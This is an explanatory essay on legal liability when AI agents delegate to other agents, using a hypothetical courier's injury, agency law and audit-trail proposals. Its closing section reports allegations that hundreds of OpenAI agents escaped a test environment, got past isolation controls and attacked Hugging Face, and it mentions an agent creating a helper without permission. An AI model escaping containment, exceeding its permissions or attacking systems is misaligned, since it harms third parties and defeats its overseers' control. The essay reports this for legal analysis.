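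This works only if the dealer was allowed to appoint someone. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* limits delegation to a few cases, such as when the act is purely mechanical, local custom allows delegation, or the principal has specially permitted it. If the dealer had no authority to delegate, Counsel Stack's *California Civil Code § 2350* makes him the colleague's principal, and the gallery owner "has no connection" with the colleague.

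The rule fits Marta's chain poorly when two companies are involved, because the logistics company's agent works for the logistics company and the retailer's agent didn't appoint it. It seems to fit better when a company's agent creates helpers for its own task, such as an agent that compares delivery firms' prices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws this analogy and discusses when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent. It also discusses whom the subagent should follow if the AI agent above it and the human principal have conflicting goals, given that the human may know far less about the subagent than the AI agent does.

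The comparison fails because software such as the bakery owner's agent is only an instrument in law. A human agent owes loyalty and must stay within his authority. The dealer picks his colleague carefully partly because he will have to pay for a bad choice. An AI agent owes no duties, owns nothing, and cannot be sued, so making it responsible to the principal for its helpers would achieve nothing. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) uses the term "agency gap" for the difference between such software and a normal agent.

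Applying section 2350 to software would be harmful. Suppose the retailer's agent creates a helper without permission and the helper sends an unsafe deadline. If a court followed the section by analogy, the retailer would not count as the helper's principal, and the claimant would be left with a computer program as the principal. Treating all the software as the retailer's instrument avoids this, because no one has then appointed an agent, and the missing permission is the retailer's own failure to restrict its tools. This problem didn't arise in *Mobley v. Workday* because the alleged agent was a company. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li misreads the ruling as treating the AI system itself as the agent.

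Agency law is still useful for outsiders who relied on an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that the rules protecting them depend largely on what they know about the agent's authority. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Under the Restatement, authority that a principal has visibly given an agent continues after it is withdrawn, for as long as the other side can reasonably believe the agent still has it. The buyer would therefore probably have to pay. But if the seller also used an AI agent, no human on the seller's side had any belief about what the buyer's agent was allowed to do when the deal closed. A court would have to ask what the seller's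 managers could reasonably have assumed from the way the buyer presented its agent.

### Keeping the chain traceable

Marta can name the logistics company in a claim because its app gave her the round. To claim against the retailer as well, she has to show who set the six o'clock time, which ordinary logs may not record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a record that shows which agent carried out an action but not which agent started the task. The logistics company's log could likewise include the message to Marta but omit the retailer's refusal to accept a later time.

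Several proposals begin by giving each agent an identifier. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, recommends that every agent have a unique, verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Because a supervising agent is also software, the trail has to continue to a person or a company. The framework acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty when agents create sub-agents.

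Other proposals would record who gave an agent its authority. *SARC* (2026) proposes recording who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, and under whose authority. A sub-agent would have only the powers that everybody above it in the chain also has, and withdrawing a power at any point would remove it for every agent further down. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the human owner issue each agent a signed credential that expires on a set date and that the owner can cancel earlier.

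These records prove that an agent had permission to act, but a lack of permission was not the problem in Marta's case. The retailer's agent was allowed to book deliveries and the other agent was allowed to plan rounds, yet the result was still dangerous. A record of authority would have caught the problem only if one of the limits had covered driving time. *Auditable Agents* similarly notes that recent work deals with who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome through a chain of agents remains largely unsolved.

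According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can yet prove which human authorised a particular action after three or four handovers. The paper goes too far in concluding that systems of many agents will stay "fundamentally unaccountable" until one can. Marta doesn't need cryptographic proof to sue the company whose app sent her out, and a court can order that company to produce its messages. The missing proof matters more to the logistics company when it wants the retailer to share the bill, and to victims who don't know whose agent harmed them.

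When one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent, each company has only its own half of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared identity system and records that each company signs, though they note that a signature shows only that the company committed itself to that version, not that the event happened. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US federal standards agency NIST, proposes linking agents to specific users and logging what they do. The proposed project would focus on agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to trace.

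In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, the Japanese researcher 松下 thinks that credentials could prove a chain from a person to one agent and then to another. He sees three unsolved problems. An update may change an agent after it is certified, credentials may reveal private information about the user, and it isn't clear who should issue them. For companies, he suggests electronic seals from officially accredited bodies, which would settle who issues the credentials but wouldn't solve the problem with updates.

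*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money to cover liability, so the company behind it would have to accept that liability by contract. With that correction, the idea suits the delivery well. At half past four, the logistics company's agent would either have accepted the booking at the company's risk or asked for a later time.

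The remaining proposal is to name a responsible person for each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this person is liable for the agent's acts but absent when it acts, and that even one agent works too fast for a person to supervise, let alone a group of agents that create others. 松下 refers to the "moral crumple zone", an arrangement that holds a human formally responsible after taking away any real chance to intervene. A named person is useful as a contact who can switch the agent off. The company should pay for harm the agent causes, since it chose how many agents one employee must watch.

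### California's claim against OpenAI

A lawsuit can avoid the question of who instructed whom, as California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face does. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It does not argue that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, a claim that doesn't depend on control over the agents.

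The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that the models behave unpredictably. Both can be true, just as someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can predict that it may bite a child without knowing which one. On this reasoning, the state has to show that the danger was apparent and the precautions were inadequate, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the messages each of the 700 agents sent to the others.

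Earlier incidents are important evidence for that, but even good records of them help only if investigators can get them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the company refused to give details of all of them.

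These are allegations in a case that has just begun. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". In August the company acknowledged that its models had got past controls meant to isolate them, and said it was tightening its test environments and adding monitoring.

Marta could build a negligence claim in the same way. She would need to show that the logistics company let an agent plan rounds without checking driving times and ignored other couriers' complaints about impossible deadlines. She wouldn't have to prove which message caused the trouble. Unlike OpenAI, which ran all the agents in its case, the retailer may never have heard those complaints, so her claim against it would be harder to make.

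The remedies differ too. California is seeking court orders, restitution, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Such a suit might force a delivery company to change its software, but it wouldn't replace the wages Marta loses while her wrist heals.
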